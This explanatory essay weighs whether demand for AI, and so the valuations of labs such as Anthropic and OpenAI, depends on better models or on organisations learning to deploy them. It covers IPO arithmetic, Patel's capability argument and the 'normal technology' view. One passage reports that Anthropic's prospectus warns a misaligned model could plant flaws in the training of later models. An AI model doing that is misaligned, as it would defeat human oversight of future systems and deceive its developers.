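# Whether demand for AI depends on model capability or on people's ability to deploy it, and what that means for AI company valuations

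## How AI companies earn money and how investors value them

AI companies charge customers to use AI models, and investors value the companies' shares by the sales they expect in future years. For the leading companies, expected sales are several times larger than current sales, so their share prices depend on demand that does not exist yet. Some people who follow the industry expect that demand to come from better models that can do work today's models cannot. Others think today's models can already do far more than anyone asks of them, and that sales will grow as people and organisations learn to use them. The difference matters to shareholders because a company that needs better models to grow loses more if progress in AI slows.

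### What a lab sells and what it spends

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Consumers pay a lab a flat monthly subscription, and employers buy a licence for each employee. Software developers pay for each token their programs send to a model or receive back. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. A lab with a large free audience can also sell advertising, as search engines do, though Anthropic was not building an advertising network when it first filed to list its shares, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

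When an AI company charges by the token, some customers bring in hundreds of times more revenue than others. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*. At those rates, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs less than two cents. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision, repeatedly rereads the same files and error messages. A job with two million tokens of input and 100,000 of output costs $12.50, about 700 times as much as the question. Under a flat subscription, the lab absorbs the cost of heavier use, and serving a heavy user can cost more than the fee brings in.

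An AI lab's main cost is computing. Training is the computation that produces a model. The lab pays for it, and for many smaller experiments, before the model earns anything, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference means running a finished model to answer a request, so its cost grows with sales. Accountants count inference for paying customers as a cost of revenue, and the percentage of revenue left after such costs is the gross margin. The remaining revenue has to cover training, salaries and marketing. A lab that stopped training would therefore save a lot of money and could keep selling its existing models, at least until a rival offered something better.

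In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors cites in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers. Investors covered the gap between revenue and costs.

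Anthropic's cash flow in 2026 was stronger than its net loss suggests. The company lost $104 billion in the nine months to September, but *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) attributes most of that to the accounting for convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the shares gain value, the company owes its lenders something worth more and must record the increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's prospectus, puts cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

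### From customers to chipmakers

Most of what a lab spends on computing goes to hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet that own very large cloud data centres. They fill those data centres with processors from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which in turn depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and on memory makers such as Micron. A dollar that a law firm pays for Claude may pass through four companies, each of which has built or ordered capacity because it expects more such spending.

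Labs commit to this capacity years ahead. *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments at about $900.9 billion when it went to the stock market, or roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) adds that some of the capacity depends on financing outside Anthropic's control. If a lab's customers buy less than it planned for, the lab may struggle to pay the hyperscaler that rents it capacity, and chipmakers get fewer orders.

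Suppliers also invest in AI labs. When Anthropic listed, seven companies that supply computing or the parts for it bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's quarterly filing, reports that Amazon, an earlier investor, recorded a gain of $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 from marking up its Anthropic stake. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune report that such markups made up about half of the recent AI profit gains at both Amazon and Google. So a fall in one lab's value lowers its suppliers' reported profits, even if the lab keeps buying as much from them.

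Critics call the pattern circular financing. A supplier invests in its customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier's sales look stronger than outside demand alone would make them. These financial links also help to explain why shares across the industry fall together. On 5 November 2026, after the Democrats' gains in the US midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had its steepest one-day drop in 19 months. Reuters attributed the drop to fears of closer scrutiny of AI, particularly of data centre construction. A limit on construction would reduce chipmakers' orders and leave labs with less capacity to sell.

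### What a share price measures

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and in theory its price is what those profits are worth today. Money due later is worth less than money in hand, because its owner could have invested it meanwhile and because it may never arrive. The discount rate expresses this as a yearly percentage. At 10 per cent, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. If *P₁*, *P₂* and so on are the expected profits of successive years and *r* is the discount rate, the value of the company is

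*V = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …*

Two invented companies, Steady and Fast, are each likely to earn $10 billion in profit next year, and investors discount their future profits at 10 per cent a year. Steady's profit grows by 3 per cent a year for ever, which makes the company worth $143 billion. That is 14 times next year's profit, a ratio known as the earnings multiple. Fast's profit grows by 50 per cent a year for five years and by 3 per cent a year after that, which makes it worth $766 billion, a multiple of 77. The first five years of profit account for only 12 per cent of Fast's value, compared with 28 per cent of Steady's.

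Now suppose investors decide that Fast's rapid growth will last three years instead of five. Next year's profit is still $10 billion and no customer has left, but the company's value falls by almost half, to $401 billion. This is why the price of a young company can move sharply on news that doesn't affect its current sales.

In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance academic Ludovic Phalippou (2026) doubts that such calculations tell anyone much about a lab. He suggests that analysts who reach $1 trillion and those who reach $1.5 trillion probably differ only in whether they assume perpetual growth of 3 or 3.5 per cent. That overstates the effect of the growth assumption, which changes Fast's value by about 7 per cent. The length of the boom affects the value far more, but it is just as hard to know in advance, so his broader complaint that "the inputs usually matter far more than the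 mathematics" holds up well.

Valuations also depend on gross margin. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44 per cent, and calculated that a margin below 35 per cent would cut the company's fair value by 70 to 81 per cent. A nine-point drop can reduce value that much because the company's other costs do not fall with the margin. If training, salaries and marketing take 30 per cent of revenue, a drop in gross margin from 44 to 35 per cent cuts profit from 14 per cent of revenue to 5 per cent.

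A company that reports a loss has no meaningful earnings multiple, so investors compare its price with its revenue. For AI labs, they usually use run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic reported that its run-rate revenue grew from about $1 billion in January 2025 to over $5 billion in August. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion gives an annual run rate of about $68 billion, but Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September.

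Run-rate revenue is useful because last year's total is a poor guide to the current size of a company that has grown more than tenfold since. It misleads readers who take it for money already earned or guaranteed. Customers who pay by the token can halve their use next month without breaking any contract. Growth rates also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 per cent in the second quarter and by 47 per cent in the third. A forecast that assumed the second quarter's growth rate would continue would have put third-quarter revenue at about $28 billion, two thirds more than the actual figure.

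Revenue figures also depend on how a lab reports sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab that reports gross records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while one that reports net records $80 of revenue. Futurum Group noted that Anthropic's gross reporting makes its headline revenue larger than a net-reporting lab's, even if both earn the same amount.

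### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's valuation

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, and a private sale to suppliers brought the total to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) ranks the IPO as the largest on record by money raised.

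When Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share for its share sale on 10 November, headlines valued the company at anywhere from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced the spread to different share counts. Anthropic expected about 13.09 billion shares to be outstanding, meaning already owned by someone, after the sale. The fully diluted count, about 18 billion, also includes options, stock units and other securities that could later become shares. At $78 a share, the first count gives $1.0 trillion and the second gives $1.4 trillion, and newspapers reported both values side by side.

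The price then rose to $83, and Anthropic itself sold about 300 million more shares than the 801.4 million it had first marketed, bringing the number of outstanding shares to roughly 13.4 billion. At the offer price, those shares were therefore worth about $1.11 trillion. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $1.49 trillion for the fully diluted valuation.

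| Share price | On outstanding shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $78, top of the proposed range | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83, offer price | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97.17, close on 19 November | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $106.45, close on 30 November | $1.43 trillion | $1.92 trillion |

The same arithmetic explains why the Associated Press reported a value of $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion. The diluted figure is better for judging how much profit the price requires, because employees who hold options and stock units will share in that profit. At the offer price, it is about 22 times run-rate revenue. The figure based on outstanding shares is fairer to compare with Apple's $5.1 trillion or Microsoft's $3.8 trillion, since newspapers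 usually calculate market values from outstanding shares.

Anthropic's share price has not settled. On 24 November it fell below $83 (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). It touched $73.85 that week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). The price rose 44 per cent in about a week, while Anthropic's sales can hardly have changed much.

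OpenAI is private, so its value is known only from occasional deals. A $122 billion funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, investors trading existing shares paid prices that implied valuations of $908 billion for OpenAI and $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Hardly anyone was willing to sell Anthropic shares at the time, so its figure is a weak guide to what a large block would have sold for.

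### Two questions about demand

Whether these prices make sense depends on future demand, and so partly on what holds demand back. Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and uses it well. Deployment is the work of putting a model to regular use, including the necessary changes in skills, data, software and procedures. Demand is capability-bound if it would grow mainly through better models, and deployment-bound if it would grow mainly through people and organisations getting better at using the models they have.

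The other question is who will spend the money. High-priced demand means each buyer spends a lot on high-value uses, such as coding agents or faster research. Mass demand means a little revenue from each of very many users, through consumer subscriptions, advertising and office licences. A lab could reach $100 billion a year with 100,000 buyers at $1 million each, or with 400 million people at $250. When Anthropic first filed to go public, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost that investors would now show whether they think AI is "a consumer story or an enterprise story". His distinction is close to this one, but an office licence at a few hundred dollars a year is an enterprise sale that still counts as mass demand.

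Better models can lead to either expensive or cheap uses of AI, and so can better habits, as these invented cases show.

| | High-priced demand | Mass demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability-bound** | A drug company would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a model that picks compounds likely to pass clinical trials, and no model does so reliably enough. | Households would subscribe to an assistant that handles their taxes and travel unchecked, but present ones make too many mistakes. |
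| **Deployment-bound** | A bank could hand much of its programming to coding agents today, but its old software lacks the automated tests that would make this safe. | Office workers have a licence and use it to polish emails, because nobody has shown them what else it can do. |

Some demand doesn't fit in just one row, because a better model can also increase demand that was limited by deployment. For example, if an agent were good enough to find its way through the bank's untested software, the bank wouldn't have to tidy that software first. Holding one factor constant shows which one was the limit. It was deployment if spending on an unchanged model keeps rising as its buyers gain experience, and capability if buyers who have changed nothing else spend more as soon as a better model arrives.

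## The case that demand waits for more capable models

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that demand for AI is limited by what the models can do. Few companies outside software were getting much value from AI at the time, and a common explanation was that any new technology takes years to spread through an economy. Patel called this explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, and wrote that people were using it "to gloss over the fact that these models just lack the capabilities" that broad economic value requires.

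### Patel's argument from hiring

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. Firms hire all the time, even though it is slow and they risk an expensive mistake because they can't easily tell a good candidate from a bad one. An AI that matched a skilled worker would avoid most of this trouble. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start another with the same skills. Patel also cites AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants join a new economy without waiting for it to reorganise around them. Patel therefore expects firms to adopt a true substitute for a skilled worker faster than they hire people. Since AI has spread slowly, Patel concludes that no such substitute exists.

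Patel also argues from wages. Knowledge workers, who mainly handle information, together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He expects that employers would spend trillions a year on tokens for a model that could do this work, and he put the labs' revenue "4 orders of magnitude" (10,000 times) lower. That exaggerates the gap. If wages come to $30 trillion, a ten-thousandth of them is $3 billion, and OpenAI alone took in $13 billion in 2025. Labs that compete on price also couldn't charge a full salary for a substitute. But Patel's conclusion still holds, because a full substitute priced at 5 per cent of the wages it replaced would bring in $1.5 trillion a year, about 22 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

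That conclusion is about models that can do a whole job, though, and labs mostly sell models that can do part of one. A new employee takes over all of a job's duties and authority. If a model can draft a contract but can't negotiate it, the firm has to divide the job, choose who checks the draft and change the procedure, so the comparison with hiring no longer applies. The firm might be slow to make these changes even if the draft is excellent. Patel's evidence doesn't show how much more firms could get out of a model that does only part of a job.

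Patel admits that he has predicted models' usefulness badly in the past. He says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3, a Google model from November 2025, five years earlier, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It did not, and he infers that work requires more than he had realised. Someone who thinks deployment limits demand could instead conclude that firms were not making use of a very capable model.

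### How a small gain in reliability can open a market

Models improve gradually, so one might expect spending to rise gradually with them. For long jobs it may not. Suppose a job has 20 steps and every step must succeed. Errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another no more likely, and nobody corrects them. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the whole job with probability

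*P = p²⁰*

Suppose also that a completed job saves the buyer $1,000, while a botched one costs $2,000 because someone has to find and repair the fault.

| Reliability per step | Jobs completed | Average gain per job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −$925 |
| 99% | 82% | $454 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $941 |

With these costs, the buyer breaks even when the model completes two thirds of the jobs, which requires about 98 per cent reliability per step. The buyer would lose $369 on an average job with a model that scores 97 per cent on a test of single steps and gain $454 with one that scores 99 per cent, even though the two models look almost equally good on the test. Spending on this kind of job would stay at zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly.

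A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes only 37 per cent of jobs with 100 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it completes 90 per cent of them. In general, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can take on jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Employers also pay experts the most for long jobs, so people who hold the capability-bound view expect seemingly small gains in reliability to bring in large sums.

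In practice, a coding agent can run tests on its own work. If it fixes nine in ten of its errors, a model that gets 95 per cent of steps right performs like one that gets 99.5 per cent right, and completes 90 per cent of the 20-step jobs. This improvement could come from a lab training a model to notice its own mistakes or from a customer writing better tests. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult jobs. If the model never fails in half of the jobs and gets 90 per cent of steps right in the other half, it still averages 95 per cent but completes 56 per cent of jobs instead of 36 per cent. A customer who can recognise the easy jobs could give them to the model today. Writing tests and choosing jobs are both part of deployment, so some buyers can cross the threshold without a new model.

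### From expert buyers to share prices

Patel writes about labour in general and doesn't discuss share prices. A narrower version of the argument covers a few kinds of high-priced work, mainly coding by AI agents and research in pharmaceuticals and materials. On this view, these uses will bring in most of the money, and demand for them depends on better models because buyers have little to learn about deploying them.

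One reason is that there are few buyers. A lab can send an engineer to every large drug company to set up its system, but it could never do that for hundreds of millions of office workers. Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over the twelve months to September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These buyers are also experts. A chemist knows which questions are worth asking and recognises an absurd answer. Experts can often check the result too, by running the program or by making the material and measuring it. Finally, the system does the work instead of helping someone else do it. The value of an AI office assistant depends on how well the employee uses it, while an agent that delivers finished and tested software depends much less on the people around it.

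Coding fits this description best, because a programmer can test software in minutes. Researchers can measure a new material in days or weeks, but they need years of clinical trials to learn whether a drug helps patients. Anyone who signs a research contract before then is betting on the outcome. Even coding needs some preparation when a buyer's software lacks tests, like the bank's in the earlier example.

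To get from this thesis to a claim about share prices, its supporters need six premises, all of them empirical.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Present sales can't justify present share prices | Valuation arithmetic, with stated assumptions about growth and margins |
| Mass demand can't make up the difference | How many people and offices will pay, and how much |
| High-priced uses could make up the difference | Budgets for software and research, and the contracts buyers sign |
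| Today's models fall short of what those uses require | Trials of today's models by people who use them well |
| Buyers would pay for better models without changing much themselves | Spending by unchanged buyers after a new model arrives |
| Labs would keep enough of the value as profit | Prices and gross margins as rivals catch up |

If all six premises are true, share prices depend on high-priced uses and on continued progress in the models. Six independent premises that are each 80 per cent likely have only a 26 per cent chance of all being true. These premises aren't independent, so the chance could be higher, but being confident in each one doesn't justify being equally confident in the conclusion.

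The premise that present sales are too small is the safest, since investors at Anthropic's offer price paid about 22 times run-rate revenue. The premise about mass demand is much weaker, and some optimistic investors don't share it. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who thinks the market is at an early stage because 300 million businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. That averages about $5,000 per business, which is closer to the price of a few office licences than to that of a research contract. Investors who agree with Bajarin can pay a high price for a lab without expecting its models to replace chemists.

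Patel himself gives grounds for doubting that labs will keep the profits. He observes that the lead changes hands among the top labs every month or so and that rivals soon copy any advance, and he expects them to copy the next breakthrough too. If that continues, better models could create enormous value while competition passes most of it on to customers. The subtitle of Patel's essay describes him as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term", but his long-term optimism is about the technology, so an investor could agree with everything he writes about capability and still decide not to buy the labs' shares.

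Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter may show that buyers respond to model quality. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals'. Users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, he writes, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions seasonal effects and problems with data retention, so the cause is uncertain. If he is right, customers moved their spending quickly when another lab had the better model, without needing years to adapt. But switching between labs doesn't add to total demand, so the episode supports the idea that each lab must keep improving to hold its market position more than the idea that the whole industry's revenue depends on better models.

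### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares, a company describes itself to investors in a prospectus, which includes a long list of "risk factors", or things that could go wrong. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and amended it twice in November. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". Anthropic also warned that a model with bad aims could use this position to plant flaws in the training of later models.

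Anthropic's account changed across the three versions of the document that Zinner (2026) compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier pace, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

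Anthropic based that decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The difference matters to investors because the decision rests partly on future models, and Anthropic hasn't told shareholders which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when they will arrive.

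Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion from the October version. He writes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own progress, uses the phrase for a possible future in which AI agents build and train new models themselves. Anthropic is moving in that direction, which gives his claim about the business plan some support. But the passages in Nolan's and Zinner's reports come from the risk factors, where Anthropic presents automating its research as a danger as well as an advantage. In the 2 November version, it also told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report by the technology site IT之家,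 includes a Chinese translation of this passage.

None of these passages goes as far as Mowshowitz's claim about losing to rivals. Fried makes a more modest claim, that shareholders are betting Anthropic "can continue to deliver models good enough to justify premium prices" while cheaper ones improve. This is her judgement, not a statement by the company, but the capability-bound view requires nothing more, because a lab can depend on releasing a better model every few months even if its models don't build themselves.

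### Context and learning on the job

The main objection to the view that demand waits for more capable models is that much expert work depends on context that nobody gives the model. An experienced engineer knows which supplier's measurements are unreliable and why the company abandoned an earlier design. If nobody has written this down, a more intelligent model with access to the same documents will still lack that knowledge. Someone at the company has to do the deployment work of recording it or connecting the model to the people who have it.

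Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply missed the point. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so the model would need special training for that laboratory, then more training for the next small task, and so on through the hundred things she does in a day. Human workers are valuable to employers because they can learn all of these tasks without a separate training programme for each.

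Patel answers the objection by comparing a model to a new employee, who also arrives without context and picks it up on the job. A model that can't do the same lacks an ability that researchers call continual learning. Patel had called it "a huge bottleneck" in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay. By December he expected labs to release a partial version during 2026, and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

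Patel finds support for this in how the labs spend their money. They buy environments in which models practise using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. A human doesn't need to practise with every program before starting a job, so Patel infers that the labs expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. He also considers a more ordinary explanation, that teaching a common skill once during training is cheaper than teaching it separately at every customer. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for the skills that differ from one company to the next, which he thinks make up a large part of most jobs.

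Patel answers only half of the objection. New employees learn partly through their own ability and partly because colleagues answer their questions, correct their mistakes and invite them to meetings. Even a model that could learn perfectly would need someone to give it passwords and feedback. A company could test which limit mattered by giving an older model and a newer one the same access to its workplace for several months. If only the newer model became useful, the limit was the ability to learn, and if both did, it was access.

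Agents have improved a lot since Patel wrote. According to Anthropic, they can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of value, because an agent can easily write more lines than a task needs. But customers are also spending more. On Rijo's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. Patel expected models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and one lab's run-rate revenue is already about $68 billion.

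Evidence from AI research challenges Patel more directly. He thought it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could discover how to build human-like AI while lacking a child's ability to learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with much less confidence.

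Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The size of the acceleration also depends on the method. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, and missing context matters least on those tasks.

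Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share that METR attributes to AI. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

*(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computing)⁰·⁴⁵*

If a lab doubles both its labour and the computing that runs its experiments, progress doubles, but doubling the labour alone would raise progress by only 46 per cent. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing to test their ideas. Once he counts this extra computing separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, faster progress depends heavily on more spending, which labs need revenue or investors to pay for.

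Even on the lower estimates, models that lack human-like learning are making AI research faster, which undermines the idea that they must learn like people before they can do valuable expert work. It doesn't refute Patel's doubt that they could discover human-like learning by themselves, and the evidence better supports his claim about whole jobs. Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, according to Zinner. Few employers understand the models better than Anthropic does or have more reason to adapt to them, so its continuing need for those people is good evidence that the models themselves are limited. It is weaker evidence about ordinary customers, who may use today's models much less effectively than Anthropic can.

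## The case that demand waits for people and organisations to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". Those technologies brought their benefits only once people had built products with them, learned to use the products and reorganised their work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They think adoption is usually slow even when a technology works well, whereas Patel dismisses slow adoption as an excuse for weak models.

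### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that improve what AI can do | Large language models | Computing power and the supply of new ideas |
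| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | Testing and correcting the product in real use |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals create simple apps | Learning new skills and habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, customs and laws change to suit it | Software becomes highly personalised | Reorganisation, regulation and the need for many parties to agree |

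AI products take time to develop because developers have to learn from real use, where mistakes can be expensive. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades to improve them through similar practice, because a car must drive fairly safely before anyone lets it practise on public roads. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every industry, or even in every firm.

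Buyers have good reason to adopt AI slowly where errors can kill people. The health software company Epic offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A hospital would have been right to insist on a long trial of its own before adopting the tool.

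Individuals can start using AI much sooner, but many use it only lightly. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey predates today's coding agents, so programmers, at least, probably use AI far more heavily now.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

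Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economist Paul David's study of factory electrification as their historical precedent. Electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine, so owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them. Many first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of production. To do this, they had to redesign the building, work out new procedures, and hire and train people differently. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and keeps all its old procedures is much like a factory with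 one large motor.

The comparison has limits. A factory owner might have had to abandon a building with decades of use left, while an office can rewrite a procedure in weeks. Motors and electricity also became better and cheaper over those 40 years, so habits weren't the only thing holding owners back. A long delay is plausible for AI too, but the earlier delay is a poor guide to how long it would last.

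The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how such a delay affects economic statistics. A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology first spends money and staff time on training people, organising data and redesigning work. Accountants record most of this as a cost, even though it builds something of lasting value. Measured productivity therefore dips or stagnates at first and rises later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

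Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them leave their normal jobs for two years to reorganise the firm's work around AI, and output falls to $9 million a year. In the third year they return to their normal jobs and output rises to $12 million. The firm loses $2 million of output over the first two years and makes it up in the third, but after 18 months the project would have looked like a failure.

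For this reason, early reports that AI hasn't raised customers' profits are weak evidence that it won't. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse a failing AI project, because a firm with one goes through the same dip. Investors could tell a temporary dip from a failure only by following firms for several years, to see whether those that reorganised pulled ahead of those that just bought licences.

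### How capability and deployment multiply

A simple calculation shows why someone might expect more from better deployment than from better models. Suppose a model could do half of a firm's work, measured by value, and the firm uses it for a tenth of that half. If *C* is the share of work the model could do and *D* is the share of that work the firm gives it, the share that AI actually does is

*R = C × D = 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%*

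| | Work the model could do | Share of it given to the model | Work AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Better model | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Better deployment | 50% | 20% | 10% |

If deployment stays at a tenth, a model that could do all of the firm's work would do only 10 per cent of it. Today's model would do the same share if the firm doubled deployment.

The example is persuasive partly because of the numbers chosen. It compares a rise of one fifth in capability with a doubling of deployment, but a rise of one fifth in either would bring AI's share to 6 per cent. Deployment looks more promising because it can grow tenfold in this firm, while capability can at most double. But doubling deployment may take the firm years, while a lab can give all its customers a better model on the same day.

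A better model may also raise deployment by itself, because it needs less setting up. Suppose the model that can do 60 per cent of the work also copes well with disorganised files, so the firm gives it 15 per cent of that work instead of 10. AI's share of all the work rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Without the wider use it would have risen only to 6 per cent, but the new model caused the whole increase. A manager who saw AI use rise might wrongly credit a recent staff training course.

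Researchers could separate the two effects by dividing similar firms at random into four groups. Two groups would keep the old model and two would get the new one at the same price. Within each pair, one group would also get help with training, data and procedures. If help alone raised AI's share more than the new model alone did, say to 10 per cent rather than 6, deployment would be the tighter limit, and the opposite result would point to capability. The experiment would have to last a few years, because a short one could measure the dip in the J-curve but end before the recovery.

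### Narayanan and Kapoor's replies to critics

User numbers don't measure how long people use a product or what they use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), in response to the common view that AI is already spreading at record speed because ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. They also argue, less convincingly, that these were curious early users and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. Growth picked up again after that, and OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026.

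They sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means making a feature available. For example, ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year, but fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically.

This example helps their case, because the models could already do more than people used them for. But it also shows that some barriers can be removed very quickly. OpenAI raised use by redesigning its product, and users didn't have to learn anything. A lab can't use a redesign to remove barriers such as a hospital's approval process or a company's unwritten knowledge.

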